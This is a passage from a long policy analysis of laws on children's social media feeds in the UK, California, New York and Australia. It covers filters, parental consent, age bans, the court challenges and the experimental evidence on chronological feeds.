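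The measurement is partly to blame for the overall result. The tracker counts children who saw at least one harmful item, and this number can stay high when the number of items falls. If a child meets an average of m harmful items in four weeks, at random times, then:

probability of meeting at least one = 1 − e^(−m)

For a child who sees ten items on average, this probability is over 99.99 per cent. If a filter halves that to five, the probability is still 99.3 per cent, and she will almost certainly give the same answer in the survey. The tracker does not separate one-off from repeated exposure, although Ofcom is considering doing so in later surveys. However, the children who saw harmful content reported an average of nearly five different kinds both times, which is evidence against a very large improvement that the survey missed.

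The overall figure of 73 per cent also includes much harmful content that the feed measures were never meant to stop. The code excludes bullying, the most common kind, from those measures. Children would also still encounter harmful comments, group chats and private messages even if their feeds were well filtered. The figure would probably have remained high even if every company had followed the feed measures closely.

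The figures for primary priority content are harder to excuse, because the code's strictest feed measure applies to it and a share of 30 per cent could have fallen a long way. If every child had encountered such content at the same average rate, halving that rate would have reduced the share to about 16 per cent. Children's rates differ, so the real fall would have been smaller. The tracker would probably have detected a drop of five points, but it recorded a rise of one point.

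Some of this content may be material that filters shouldn't remove. The tracker's eating-disorder category, by far the largest part of the total, includes extreme exercise and posts that merely show someone with an eating disorder, such as a person describing their recovery. An increase in harmful posts could also have cancelled out the effect of better filters. This can't be ruled out because the tracker has no comparison group of children outside the law.

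Still, the most likely explanation is that companies applied the filters weakly or to too few children. Companies assess their own risk, and the result determines which measures they must take. techUK's *Ofcom publishes first post-OSA assessment of the tech sector* reports that in Ofcom's first review of these assessments, in December 2025, no service had rated itself at high risk of exposing children to suicide or self-harm content. A medium rating is enough to require the filter, but Ofcom thought some services had given poor justifications for low or negligible ratings. Many had also paid little attention to design risks, such as how visible their algorithms made harmful content.

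Enforcement on feeds also came late. Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told the Financial Times in November 2025 that it would act against platforms that could not prove their algorithms protected children, according to Biometric Update's *Effectiveness of age gates for social media algorithms, chatbots next targets*. The TikTok investigation followed eight months later. Eastern Eye reports that Meta, TikTok and X are challenging Ofcom's powers in court, which could delay enforcement further.

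Stronger enforcement could therefore considerably reduce children's exposure to the worst content, even if companies kept ranking the other posts as they do now. The limits of filtering would then become clearer, because long sessions and repeated exposure to permitted posts would account for a larger share of the remaining harm.

Companies hold the data that could distinguish between these explanations. They could use their logs to measure how often flagged posts still reached under-18s, how many of those posts each child saw, and how many children received the adult feed. Ofcom has sent Meta, TikTok and YouTube legally binding requests for information on how they detect harmful content and keep it from children, and in May 2026 it was reviewing their answers.

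## Laws that switch off personalised feeds

The UK's filter removes some posts from a child's feed, but the rest are still ranked by predicted engagement. California and New York have gone further and barred companies from personalising a minor's feed unless a parent agrees. A second California law removes the parental exception for under-16s, and Australia has passed an opt-out that adults can use too. These laws address the ranking objective more directly than an age limit does, because they stop companies from personalising some users' feeds.

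### What counts as an "addictive feed"

California's SB 976, the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, became law in September 2024. It bars companies from giving a minor an "addictive feed" without verifiable parental consent. Edward Davila, the federal judge hearing the main challenges to the law, sets out its definition in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Under it, a feed is addictive if it shows several pieces of media shared by users and chooses or orders them using information that the user provided or that is otherwise associated with the user or the user's device.

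Despite the name, the definition does not mention addiction or engagement. It depends on the information that goes into the ranking, whatever the ranking is built to raise. Several exceptions narrow it. A company can still:

- show search results, if it does not tie the search terms to the user
- show posts from a creator the user has expressly asked for, and obey a request to block a creator's posts or move them up or down
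- deliver private messages
- offer the next item in a creator's existing series, if it does not play automatically
- use privacy settings and signals about whether the user is a minor

The table applies this definition to five possible feeds for a 15-year-old girl whose parents have not consented. The last two answers are interpretations of the text, not court rulings.

| Feed | Uses information about her? | Allowed under SB 976? |
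|---|---|---|
| Videos she will probably watch longest | Yes | No |
| Videos she would probably call worth her time, predicted from her survey answers | Yes | No |
| Latest posts from accounts she follows | Only her express choices | Yes |
| Most-watched videos in the country | No | Apparently yes |
| Videos that independent reviewers rated highest | No | Apparently yes |

The law therefore treats personalised feeds the same way whether they are built to raise watch time or satisfaction. It also seems to permit a national chart of the most-watched videos, which ranks only by engagement. A company could use such a chart to keep minors scrolling without using their data.

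The exception for express requests leaves a little room for a better feed. A child could ask to see her friends' posts first and never see a certain influencer's, and the company could comply. But the exception covers only what she has asked for, and a system that predicted her other wishes from those requests would again be using information about her. The exception for age signals lets a company switch off personalisation and still run a British-style filter on minors' feeds.

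### Parental consent in California and New York

Under SB 976, a parent can also limit the child's time on a personalised feed, with one hour a day as the starting limit, or set a non-personalised feed as the child's default. Until the end of 2026, the feed rule applies only to users a company knows are minors. From 1 January 2027, companies must apply it to every user they have not "reasonably determined" to be an adult, as Nelson (2025) explains in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, a federal appeals court's opinion on the law.

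New York passed its SAFE for Kids Act in June 2024, but it could not take effect until the state's attorney general wrote detailed rules. She published them on 28 July 2026, and they apply from 25 January 2027. According to Hunton's *New York Attorney General Releases Final Rules for SAFE for Kids Act*, the rules cover a platform if its users spend at least 20 per cent of their time on personalised feeds, measured over any six months. Platforms with fewer than 5 million monthly users, or fewer than 20,000 monthly users who are minors, are exempt unless minors are their main audience.

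The 20 per cent threshold gives some companies another way to avoid coverage. An app whose users spend 50 minutes a day messaging and 15 minutes on a personalised feed is covered, because the feed takes 23 per cent of their time. If the company shifted four of the feed minutes to a tab of recent posts, the feed's share would fall to 17 per cent and the app would no longer be covered, even though its ranking had not changed. A service that consists almost entirely of recommended video could not do this without becoming a different product.

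Minors in New York will by default see posts from accounts they follow or have selected, in a fixed order such as newest first, according to Mondaq's *New York Becomes First State To Restrict Addictive Social Media Features*. Companies cannot send them notifications between midnight and 6 a.m. without consent. If a parent has not consented, the platform must still let the minor use what is available without the personalised feed, according to Mondaq's *New York's Final Rules For Kids Set A New Benchmark*.

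Turning the personalised feed on takes several steps. The company tells the minor that it needs a parent's consent and asks the minor for permission to seek it. It may contact the parent only after the minor agrees, and the parent has to pass an age check as well. Either can withdraw later. A fifteen-year-old who wants the feed will probably persist, but one who doesn't much care will stay with the default.

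The effect of these laws depends on how many parents consent to personalised feeds for their children. If parents consented for 800 of every 1,000 minors, only 200 would be without a personalised feed, and the law would mostly have added paperwork. SB 976 originally required companies to report each year how many minors they served and how many had a parent's consent, which would have provided this figure for California. Judge Davila blocked this requirement in 2024 on free-speech grounds, and the state did not appeal.

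### AB 1709 as a conditional ban

California's second law, AB 1709, began as an Australian-style age limit that would have barred under-16s from having accounts, according to CalMatters' *AB 1709* (2026), a record of the bill's versions. Legislators rewrote it to prohibit "addictive features" for under-16s instead, but kept findings in favour of a minimum age. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

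The Act names two such features, personalised feeds and autoplay, and lets the state's attorney general add more. Its definition of a personalised feed is nearly identical to SB 976's, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The rules apply even if a parent consents. Silberling reports in *Meta, Google, and TikTok sue California AG over teen social media law* that a platform that does not remove the features must delete its under-16s' accounts and risks a fine of up to $50,000 for each affected child.

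A fifteen-year-old who keeps an Instagram account under a law that switches off personalised feeds will have a reduced version of the app. Sunny K S explains in *Can Teens Keep Instagram Without the Algorithm?* that the teenager could still search, send messages and tap on a video from a creator she follows, but Instagram could not use what she had watched to choose her next videos. Instagram already offers a feed of followed accounts with the newest posts first, so it would not have to build one.

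The digital rights group EFF argued that the amended bill still banned under-16s from access. Meta put it more exactly in its lawsuit, quoted by Silberling, saying it would have to delete minors' accounts "unless it changes these practices". Whether AB 1709 works as a ban or switches off personalised feeds therefore depends on what each company finds worthwhile.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company earns $60 a year from an under-16's account with a personalised feed and autoplay, and $35 from one without them. The reduced version costs $5 per child to run. The company has four options.

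| Option | Yearly result per child | What the child gets |
|---|---|---|
| Keep both features | $60, less a fine of up to $50,000 | The same feed as before |
| Remove both features | $30 | A non-personalised feed |
| Delete the account | $0 | No account |
| Replace the watch-time objective with predicted satisfaction, still personalised | Less than $60, less the same fine | A better feed |

The company would remove the features. It would have another reason to do so if children who stay are likely to use the full version at 18. But if an account earned only $4 without the features, the company would save $1 a year by deleting it, and would gain overall unless the child's later use was worth more. A video service whose users follow hardly anyone is more likely to gain from deleting accounts than one built around friends.

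On this reading, a company gains nothing under AB 1709 by changing its objective, since the last option carries the same maximum fine as the first. That might not hold, because AB 1709 introduces its list as "psychologically exploitative features intended to maximize engagement that foreseeably lead to compulsive use". If those words only describe personalised feeds and autoplay, every personalised feed is prohibited. If they limit the list, a company could argue that a feed ranked by predicted satisfaction is not intended to maximise engagement and is therefore lawful for under-16s. If a court accepted this argument, companies would have an incentive to change the objective, and judges would have to decide what a ranking system is intended to do. The first reading seems more natural, because the legislature defined personalised feeds solely by their use of data.

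The law also gives companies some unhelpful incentives. A company earns more from a fifteen-year-old it mistakes for sixteen, so it benefits from checks that overestimate age, although the Act requires "reasonable measures". It can also try to recover lost usage time through features that the law does not name, such as streaks. The attorney general's power to add features to the law's list exists partly to counter this, but a regulator who adds them one at a time will usually lag behind the company's designers.

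### Australia's opt-out for everyone

Australia's Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November 2026. Platforms will have to let users opt out of algorithmic feeds, a right the government has promoted as "My Feed, My Way". They must also write annual risk assessments that flag major design changes, such as endless scrolling, that create new harms, according to Smalley (2026), in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*.

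Australia's feed law gives users in general the right to opt out of personalised feeds. Under-16s cannot lawfully hold accounts on the main platforms there, so most people who can save that setting will be 16 or over, and most of them will be adults. The age limit itself does not change how the platforms rank posts.

An opt-out leaves the ranked feed in place until someone changes the setting. In September, the US government's missions in Australia objected to the possibility of "forced chronological feeds or opt-in recommendation systems". The Act as passed is milder than either of those measures. It will start to apply in about a year. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, gives the maximum penalty as A$109 million or 5 per cent of a company's global revenue. Users will also be able to sue companies directly.

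The European Union has had a similar rule since August 2023, when its Digital Services Act began to require very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling. Public figures on how many Europeans use these versions are scarce, so it is hard to predict from Europe how many Australians will opt out. The design of the setting matters, because people who have to choose again at every visit will soon give up. In October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ruled against Meta in a case brought by the campaign group Bits of Freedom, because Facebook and Instagram returned people to the ranked feed after they had chosen the alternative.

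If 5 per cent of a million users opt out of the ranked feed, 50,000 leave it and 950,000 stay. Under New York's default, if only 5 per cent of the same million obtained consent, 50,000 would have the ranked feed and 950,000 would not. The non-personalised feed would then have 19 times as many users under New York's law, even if the feeds available under both laws were identical.

The duty to assess risk might eventually matter more than the opt-out. Information Age reports that the assessments must cover addictive tools, and Smalley writes that platforms must detect and reduce risks from harmful content. A company that identified its ranking objective as a source of these risks would find it hard to keep that objective unchanged. But companies write the assessments themselves, and Prins Ralston, head of the Australian Computer Society, has called for independent testing by people able to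 inspect the algorithm.

### Whether a personalised feed is speech

American courts may decide how much of these state laws survives. Social media companies argue that a personalised feed is their own speech, which the First Amendment protects, and the states argue that it is an automatic response to what users do.

In the leading case, *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Texas and Florida laws that limited how platforms could moderate posts. The Court treated a feed shaped by a company's own content standards as expression, much like an edited newspaper. It expressly did not decide whether the same applies to algorithms that "respond solely to how users act online". EPIC, a privacy group that supported California in court, illustrates the distinction in its *Amicus Briefs*. Demoting racist posts because they break a company's rules is probably expressive, while showing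 people whatever similar users spent most time on probably is not.

The trade association NetChoice, whose members include Google, Meta and X, brought both a facial and an as-applied challenge to SB 976. A facial challenge attacks a law across all its applications and requires proof that the unconstitutional ones substantially outweigh the rest, while an as-applied challenge concerns particular companies. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected both challenges to the feed rule. Judge Nelson, writing for the court, placed feeds on a spectrum from algorithms that carry out human editorial directions and promote the platform's own message to algorithms that give users what they appear to want. Judges would have to examine each company's algorithm to place it on that spectrum, so NetChoice could not bring the as-applied claim on its members'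 behalf. It also had not shown enough about feeds in general to support the facial challenge.

The same ruling also blocked SB 976's default setting that hid like counts from minors, because it restricted speech based on its content. The ruling left in place a rule that made minors' accounts private by default.

Google, Meta and TikTok then sued individually and described how their feeds work. On 5 August 2026 Davila refused to block the feed rule. Each company had said that its feed carries a message, roughly that the user will find these posts interesting. Davila answered that the companies do not judge what is interesting, because they leave that to a model that predicts what will keep a user engaged. The result, he wrote, "is merely a mirror" that reflects users' perceived interests. The companies had pointed out that human employees chose the objective of maximising engagement, but he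 did not accept that this made the feeds expressive. Later that month he declined to suspend the rule while the companies appealed, finding that they had not shown irreparable harm, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026).

Describing a personalised feed as a mirror of its users is questionable. X's published weights count a predicted reply ten times as much as a predicted like, and a different company could reverse them and produce a different feed from the same behaviour. Audits of Twitter also found that the ranked feed only weakly matched what people said they wanted, and that for political posts it did worse than showing the newest first. The companies are right that human choices shape the feed, but those choices do not necessarily express anything. Someone who sets the weight on replies has decided which behaviour to encourage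 and may have no view of the posts' content. Davila quotes a similar point from EPIC's brief, that such choices "are designed to evaluate users, not messages".

Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to the ruling on behalf of users as well as the company. In *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights*, Calvert (2026) argues that it harms minors' ability to find lawful content efficiently. The California Attorney General's office says in its account of SB 976 that young people can still search, follow sources and see a chronological feed. Both describe the law correctly, but they disagree about how much convenience a state may take away.

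On the Ninth Circuit's spectrum, the claim to protection is weakest for a feed designed only to maximise watch time and stronger for one that reflects the company's judgment of what is good for a fifteen-year-old. A company that changed its objective in that direction might therefore win the right to show minors a personalised feed without asking their parents. It might also keep its existing feed and just describe it in more editorial language.

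The challenges to AB 1709 are at an earlier stage. On 4 November 2026, Google, Meta and TikTok filed separate suits, relying on the First Amendment and the federal statute that protects platforms from liability for what others post. The Los Angeles Times' *Social media companies sue California over new law restricting use for children* (2026) describes TikTok's main example, a mother who has linked her account to her daughter's, set a 30-minute limit and decided that a personalised feed of musicians and science educators suits the family. She could consent to that feed under SB 976 but not under AB 1709.

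SB 976 and AB 1709 define the feed in nearly the same words, so the Ninth Circuit's decision on the SB 976 appeal, which it will probably hear next spring, should settle much of the argument about expression. But a court could still uphold SB 976 and strike down AB 1709, because AB 1709 places a heavier burden on a minor's right to receive information. SB 976 lets families who do not share California's worries opt out, as the Ninth Circuit noted, while AB 1709 has no such exception and allows a minor to lose the whole account.

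NetChoice has also sued over New York's rules, asking a federal judge to block them before they begin in January, according to *NetChoice sues to block New York's social media feed rules* (2026). New York is in a different federal circuit, whose judges do not have to follow the Ninth Circuit's rulings.

### What happened when researchers removed the ranking

The legal argument depends on the assumption that a non-personalised feed is better for minors. Nobody has yet tested that assumption in a large randomised trial on minors, but two field experiments have tested it on adults.

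The first experiment took place during the 2020 American election, on earlier versions of the feeds. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to move a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a feed that showed the newest posts first, while a comparison group kept the ranked feed. The study lasted three months and had more than 20,000 participants on each platform.

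People on the chronological feeds spent substantially less time on the platforms and reacted to fewer posts. On both platforms, they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. The chronological feeds did not significantly alter how polarised people were, how much they knew about politics or the other main attitudes that the researchers measured.

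Critics later noted that Meta had temporarily changed its ranking around the election to limit misinformation. The ranked feed in the comparison therefore probably contained less misinformation than usual, so the study may overestimate how much untrustworthy material a chronological feed adds.

The experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues helps to explain why attitudes did not move. Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one made some political opinions more conservative, but switching from ranked to chronological produced no comparable change. This suggests that turning ranking off does not simply reverse its effect on opinion.

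Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason. The ranked feed led participants to follow more conservative activists, and they kept following them after the ranking was turned off. The chronological feed then showed them all of those activists' posts. The comparison is imperfect because participants had chosen their original feed, so the two groups differed from the start. Seven weeks may also be too short for opinions to move back.

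This matters for children who already have accounts. When AB 1709 takes effect, a fifteen-year-old who has used Instagram for two years will still follow the accounts that its recommendations helped her find. If several of them post about extreme dieting, the law will stop Instagram from adding more, but she will still get everything those accounts publish. A child who joins afterwards will find accounts through friends and search. The law will therefore probably protect new users more than existing ones, unless platforms also prompt teenagers to review whom they follow. This prediction extends a finding about political accounts to a different kind of account, and no one has tested it.

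Neither experiment settles how switching off personalised feeds would affect the time teenagers spend on social media. Adults cut their use of Facebook and Instagram, where they followed friends and family. A teenager who follows few people on a video app might reach the end of a feed of followed accounts in minutes, and might then put the phone down or open another app.

### Recency is a ranking rule too

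A chronological feed also favours the newest posts and the accounts that post most. Suppose a girl follows 50 friends who each post once every two days and 5 professional creators who each post 20 times a day. Her friends produce 25 posts a day and the creators produce 100. If she reads the 40 newest posts, about 32 come from creators and 8 from friends. If the creators double their output, she sees about 36 of their posts and 4 from friends. This gives every creator a reason to post more often but not to make better posts.

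Ranking systems were partly a response to this problem, and X still lowers the score of an account's second and third posts for the same reason. But a company can solve it without personal data. If the feed showed at most two posts a day from any account, the girl would see 10 posts from creators and all 25 from friends. This cap uses no information about her beyond the accounts she chose, so SB 976 appears to allow it.

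A second worry is that chronological feeds show worse posts. Guess and colleagues found more untrustworthy content in them, which supports this worry, and a chronological feed cannot demote a rumour that a followed account has shared. But they also found less incivility on Facebook, and in the 2023 audit of Twitter, the chronological tweets expressed less anger than the ranked ones. For self-harm and diet content, the source of the posts matters more than their order, and a feed of followed accounts leaves out the strangers who supply much of it. The company can also still remove such posts from minors' feeds by rule.

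The objection is stronger when it concerns what a child would miss. TikTok's ranking also selects musicians and science educators who are strangers to the child. She can find them by searching if she knows what to look for, but a recommendation can introduce her to a subject she has never heard of. A feed limited to followed accounts removes these valuable discoveries along with the harmful ones.

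Ranking by recency may also encourage frequent checking, since a friend's post drops out of view within hours. It is unknown whether this offsets the loss of more gripping recommendations for teenagers, but total time fell among adults.

### An objective removed for some users

Kleinberg and colleagues' model of impulsive use shows what a user can lose when good recommendations disappear along with bad ones. In the earlier example, a user on a highly "moreish" feed gained only 1 unit of welfare from a nine-item visit. Suppose a chronological feed lowers the chance that an item keeps her scrolling on impulse from 0.8 to 0.3 but also shows her duller posts, while her considered interest lasts as long as before.

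| Feed | Average value of an item | Chance an item holds her impulsively | Items per visit | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked for engagement | 2 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Chronological, slightly duller | 1.6 | 0.3 | 5.4 | 2.6 |
| Chronological, much duller | 1.2 | 0.3 | 5.4 | 0.6 |
| Ranked for value, without the pull | 2 | 0.3 | 5.4 | 4.6 |

Switching off the personalised feed helps her only if the average item is still worth more than about 1.29. Below that, she loses more from dull posts than she gains from shorter visits. Visits are equally short in the last three rows, so a regulator who measured only time spent could not tell a good replacement feed from a poor one.

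The last row is a correction to the ranking objective itself, which none of these laws requires. A switch-off replaces the engagement objective with a simple sorting rule for the users it covers. This is a larger change than an age limit or a filter, because children who remain on the service no longer have a feed built from predictions about what will hold their attention. It may be enough for a child whom the ranked feed was harming.

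It fails the other two tests for a correction. In California the protection weakens at 16, when a parent can consent to the personalised feed, and ends at 18. New York's rules require platforms to let minors update their age status when they turn 18, after which the company can give them the personalised feed it already runs for adults. Australia's opt-out has no end date, but it protects only people who use it. In all three places a company still earns more when people stay longer, and it will keep improving the engagement-ranked feed for everyone who has it.

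## Whether a minimum age can be a correction in its own right

Many critics of age limits say a ban treats the wrong problem. In *Social media age bans will fail because they are not radical enough*, Couldry (2026) calls bans "a half-measure" and wants governments to prohibit business models that exploit attention. Brookings' *Social media bans fail Black youth as a long-term solution* argues that legislators "treat access as the disease rather than a symptom". The psychologist Jessica Schleider (2026) writes that bans "let the real problems persist unchecked". In an analysis summarized by BMJ Group, Amrit Kaur Purba and colleagues warn that governments may end up "leaving root causes unchanged".

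None of them sets out the argument formally, but it can be put as three premises:

1. The harm comes from the ranking objective.
2. A minimum age leaves that objective in place for everyone the service still serves.
3. A remedy that leaves the cause in place does not correct the failure.

If all three claims are true, a minimum age is not a correction, however well a government enforces it. There is a serious objection to each claim.

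### Is the ranking the cause?

Defenders of age limits can argue that the harm comes from giving an engagement-ranked feed to someone too young to handle it. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a ban can help users who underestimate their own impulsiveness. If most people learn to judge their impulsiveness by 16, a minimum age of 16 removes one of the two conditions for the harm, the user who is too young to handle the feed.

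Teenagers describe both conditions. Born in Bradford's *Adolescent perspectives on potential social media restrictions for under 16s* (2026) reports on six focus groups with 28 teenagers aged 12 to 15 in the north of England. One said of social media, "I know I would find it difficult to manage myself". Those who distinguished between app features named short, algorithm-driven video as the most addictive.

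Audits of Twitter found that engagement departs from what adult users want, so immaturity can't explain the gap. Immaturity can explain why the same feed does a child more harm than an adult, so a government could be right to keep children away from these feeds, but doing so would leave the gap uncorrected.

Some of the causes may lie outside the phone. Persuasion's *Teen social media bans miss the point* notes that about half of *The Anxious Generation*, Jonathan Haidt's influential book against phone-based childhoods, concerns unmet needs that push children towards screens. The Bradford teenagers complained that they had few safe places left to meet, and neither an age limit nor a better ranking would provide more.

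### The collective trap

A collective trap is a harder case for the first premise because it could exist under any ranking. Each person joins because the others have, although many would prefer that nobody had. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues looked for such a trap among more than 1,000 American college students in the summer of 2023.

Researchers asked university students who used TikTok or Instagram how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. They then asked how much each student would need if all the other participating students at the university had been offered money to deactivate too. Each student also chose between leaving things as they were and deactivating every participant's account, including their own. The researchers asked those who chose deactivation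 how much money they would give up to get it.

| Average among active users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed once the others had been asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

The first row gives the ordinary measure of consumer benefit, $55 a month for TikTok, by comparing using the app with being the one person who doesn't. Compared with a campus where nobody had TikTok, the average user was $24 worse off, and quitting alone would have made them another $55 worse off, so being left out was worth about −$79. Users most often said they stayed for fear of missing out. The same procedure gave map apps a large positive value, so it does not produce negative values for every product.

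The results are less certain for children. The participants were college students, and only 57 per cent of those who began the TikTok survey and 46 per cent of those who began the Instagram one agreed to take part in the deactivation study. The mass deactivation never happened because the researchers did not recruit the required two-thirds of students at any university. Users also disagreed in ways the average does not show, since the median Instagram user would have needed $10 to accept a shutdown. Younger people may feel less trapped. In a nationally representative American survey from February 2026, 31.9 per cent of 12- to 18-year-olds said they would prefer a world without social media, while 72.5 per cent of parents wanted such a world for their child.

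If students stay on a platform because leaving would cut them off from their peers, changing the ranking may not free them to leave. A TikTok that ranked videos by what students valued would still leave non-users out of the conversation. A ban addresses this problem directly, because the law can "coordinate everyone so that they exit at once". *There Is a Better Way to Get Kids Off Screens* (Bursztyn and Sunstein, 2026) presents this case for a ban before arguing for other measures.

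But a coordinated exit may not last. About 70 per cent of users on both apps still wanted payment to leave once the other students had been asked to leave too. If they had stayed only because the others did, most would have left willingly. Bursztyn and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone does better if all stay off the apps, but each person gains by using them anyway. A ban on that kind of product has to get people to leave together and then keep them from returning.

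### Has the Australian ban loosened the trap?

The best sign that the minimum age has worked as a correction is a change in children's beliefs about each other. In the eSafety Commissioner's evaluation, the share of 10- to 15-year-olds who agreed that most children their age use social media fell 11 percentage points within three months, from 85.1 to 74.0 per cent, while actual use fell by less than five points. Beliefs may be changing ahead of behaviour, but about three-quarters of the children still believed, correctly, that most of their peers were using social media.

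Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bans Fail*, estimated how far beliefs would have to move. They surveyed 507 Australians aged 14 to 18 in March and April 2026. Among 14- and 15-year-olds, 63.8 per cent had used a banned platform in the past week, compared with 87.1 per cent of those aged 16 to 18. Taking the older group as a guide to what the younger one would have done without the law gives:

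compliance = 1 − 63.8/87.1 ≈ 27 per cent

This is probably too high, because use rises with age anyway. The regulator compared the same children before and after the ban and found a much smaller change.

In a second survey of 328 teenagers, 14- and 15-year-olds thought on average that 30 per cent of their peers were complying, and said that 68 per cent would have to comply before they did so themselves. The researchers used these answers to ask where compliance would settle. Let x be the share of teenagers who comply, and F(x) the share who would be willing to comply if they saw x doing so. Compliance rises when F(x) is greater than x, because more teenagers are willing to comply than are complying, and falls when F(x) is less than x. It is stable only where the two are equal and compliance returns to that level after a small change.

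In the survey, F(x) was below x at almost every level and equalled it only at about 15 per cent. Answers to another question gave a similar figure. About 42 per cent of those complying said they would stop if only a third of their peers complied, which would reduce compliance from 27 per cent to about 16. The revised version of *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) reports that compliance had fallen to about 5 per cent two months later.

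Answers to hypothetical questions are only a rough guide to what teenagers would do. Two of the authors also have a commercial interest in alternatives to bans: Bursztyn runs a company that makes digital wellness tools, and Duckworth advises it and holds shares. The paper recommends time limits as one alternative, though it also suggests ways to make a ban work better. Its model predicted a fall, and the fall to 5 per cent was larger than predicted.

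If the estimates are right, compliance has no tipping point past which stricter enforcement could be relaxed. Even if 80 per cent of teenagers were off the platforms, fewer than 80 per cent would be willing to stay off. Companies would have to keep closing accounts until attitudes changed. Attitudes did not yet favour compliance, as 44 per cent of respondents said compliers were less popular than other teenagers and only 5 per cent said they were more popular.

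An age limit of 16 also divides school classes. The 15-year-olds in the survey reported that nearly four in ten of their classmates were already 16 or over and could use the platforms openly. The Bradford teenagers also feared this division, and one of the youngest in the year expected to fit in again only after getting the apps back. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest setting the limit by school grade, so that friends gain access together. Children who reach their teens without ever having had an account may also feel less drawn to the platforms, which would make the trap easier to escape in later years.

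The first premise is therefore only partly true. A minimum age could correct a trap that a better ranking would leave in place, although Australia's has not yet done so. The two causes also overlap. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), by the economists who ran the student experiment, says their results support restrictions on children's use but "particularly" strengthen the case for regulating platform and algorithm features that make non-users feel left out. A company in such a market can raise demand by making things worse for non-users, without improving the product.

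### Does losing children change what companies build?

The Australian ban does not mention ranking objectives, so the second premise describes the law correctly. It could still be wrong about the law's effects if losing young users, or the threat of losing them, led companies to build better feeds.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company earns 100 a year, including 15 from children under the age limit. Switching a user to a better ranking objective would reduce the company's earnings from that user by 5 per cent.

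| Law | Old objective | New objective for everyone | New objective for children only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 100 | 95 | 99.25 |
| Ban with no exceptions | 85 | 80.75 | 85 |
| Ban lifted if children get the new objective | 85 | 95 | 99.25 |
| Ban lifted if everyone gets the new objective | 85 | 95 | 85 |

A ban with no exceptions gives the company no reason to change its ranking objective, because it loses the children whatever it does. The company would change the objective to get a ban lifted, but only for children if the law allowed that. To get the new objective for everyone, a government would have to make it a condition of readmitting children, and the company would agree only if children brought in more money than the change cost. The threat of a ban is strongest before the ban starts, while the company might still avoid it.

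The share of revenue that comes from children varies widely between services. Raffoul, Ward and colleagues estimated in a 2023 study that under-18s accounted for 41 per cent of Snapchat's advertising revenue in the United States in 2022, 35 per cent of TikTok's, 27 per cent of YouTube's and 16 per cent of Instagram's. These estimates come from simulations based on public data, and the shares for under-16s would be lower. A ban in one country costs a global company only what it earns from children there, and in Australia most children who had accounts have kept them.

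eSafety, the Australian regulator, describes its law as though it were conditional. It says the aim is to stop companies with harmful features from reaching children "until those services are safer by design". Government lawyers have likewise suggested that Reddit could build a version for children. But the Act does not promise to readmit a service that adopts a better ranking objective, so a company that paid for one could not count on getting its young users back.

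The product changes since the ban mostly concern age. eSafety credits the law with prompting Apple to expand its parental controls, and says the company's chief executive told the prime minister by phone that the policy had inspired Apple's age signals. Google announced a system that lets parents share a child's age range with apps. An app could use that signal to rank a child's feed differently, but neither company announced a requirement to do so. eSafety gave these as examples of the law's wider benefits and did not mention any platform that had changed its ranking, though it would have had good reason to.

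American companies have also faced legal claims over design. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the design of Instagram and YouTube, according to Politics and Rights Review's *Social Media Ban* (2026). Later that year, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general for $17 billion. EFF's David Greene, writing in Techdirt, says the settlement requires age estimation for all users and restricts teenagers' accounts in ways that only parents can change. So even a dispute over product design led to more age checks. The clearest recent change to a ranking objective, X's higher weight on replies to friends, followed complaints about ragebait and was unrelated to any age limit.

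The evidence so far therefore supports the second premise. Purba and colleagues expect companies to respond to restrictions as tobacco and alcohol firms have, for instance by disputing what counts as social media and investing in products that the rules don't cover. Such investment would change what companies build, but it would not be a correction.

### The comparison with a drinking age

In July 2026, after a study showed that most teenagers were still online, the Australian government defended its social media ban by likening it to minimum drinking age laws (iTnews, *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online*, 2026). A drinking age protects people whom a society considers too young for a product that adults may choose. It is not meant to change the product, and few would call it pointless just because some teenagers get hold of beer. On this view, the critics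 expect a minimum age to do something it was never meant to do.

The comparison with a drinking age is fair to that extent. Delay can be worthwhile even if the product stays the same, and a law can still help other children when some evade it. But a drinking age isn't meant to correct what alcohol does to adults, and governments also tax alcohol, control its sale and restrict its advertising. Anyone who uses the comparison to defend the ban is therefore defending it as protection and accepting the third premise, that the ban does not correct the cause.

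The comparison with alcohol fails in a way that matters for the choice of remedy, because a feed adjusts to its user. A girl who lingers on diet videos may be shown more of them, whereas a drinker who is prone to addiction does not find that the next bottle is stronger. The risk from a feed is therefore greatest for those who respond most to it, and a limit based on age alone cannot separate a vulnerable sixteen-year-old from a resilient one.

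Alcohol cannot stop being intoxicating without becoming a different product, so keeping children away from it is a sensible response to a danger the maker cannot remove. A feed's objective is a set of weights that a company can change quickly, and children could still use the service afterwards. If brewers could remove the harm from beer as easily, a drinking age alone would seem inadequate. A minimum age for social media that leaves the ranking objective in place seems inadequate for the same reason.

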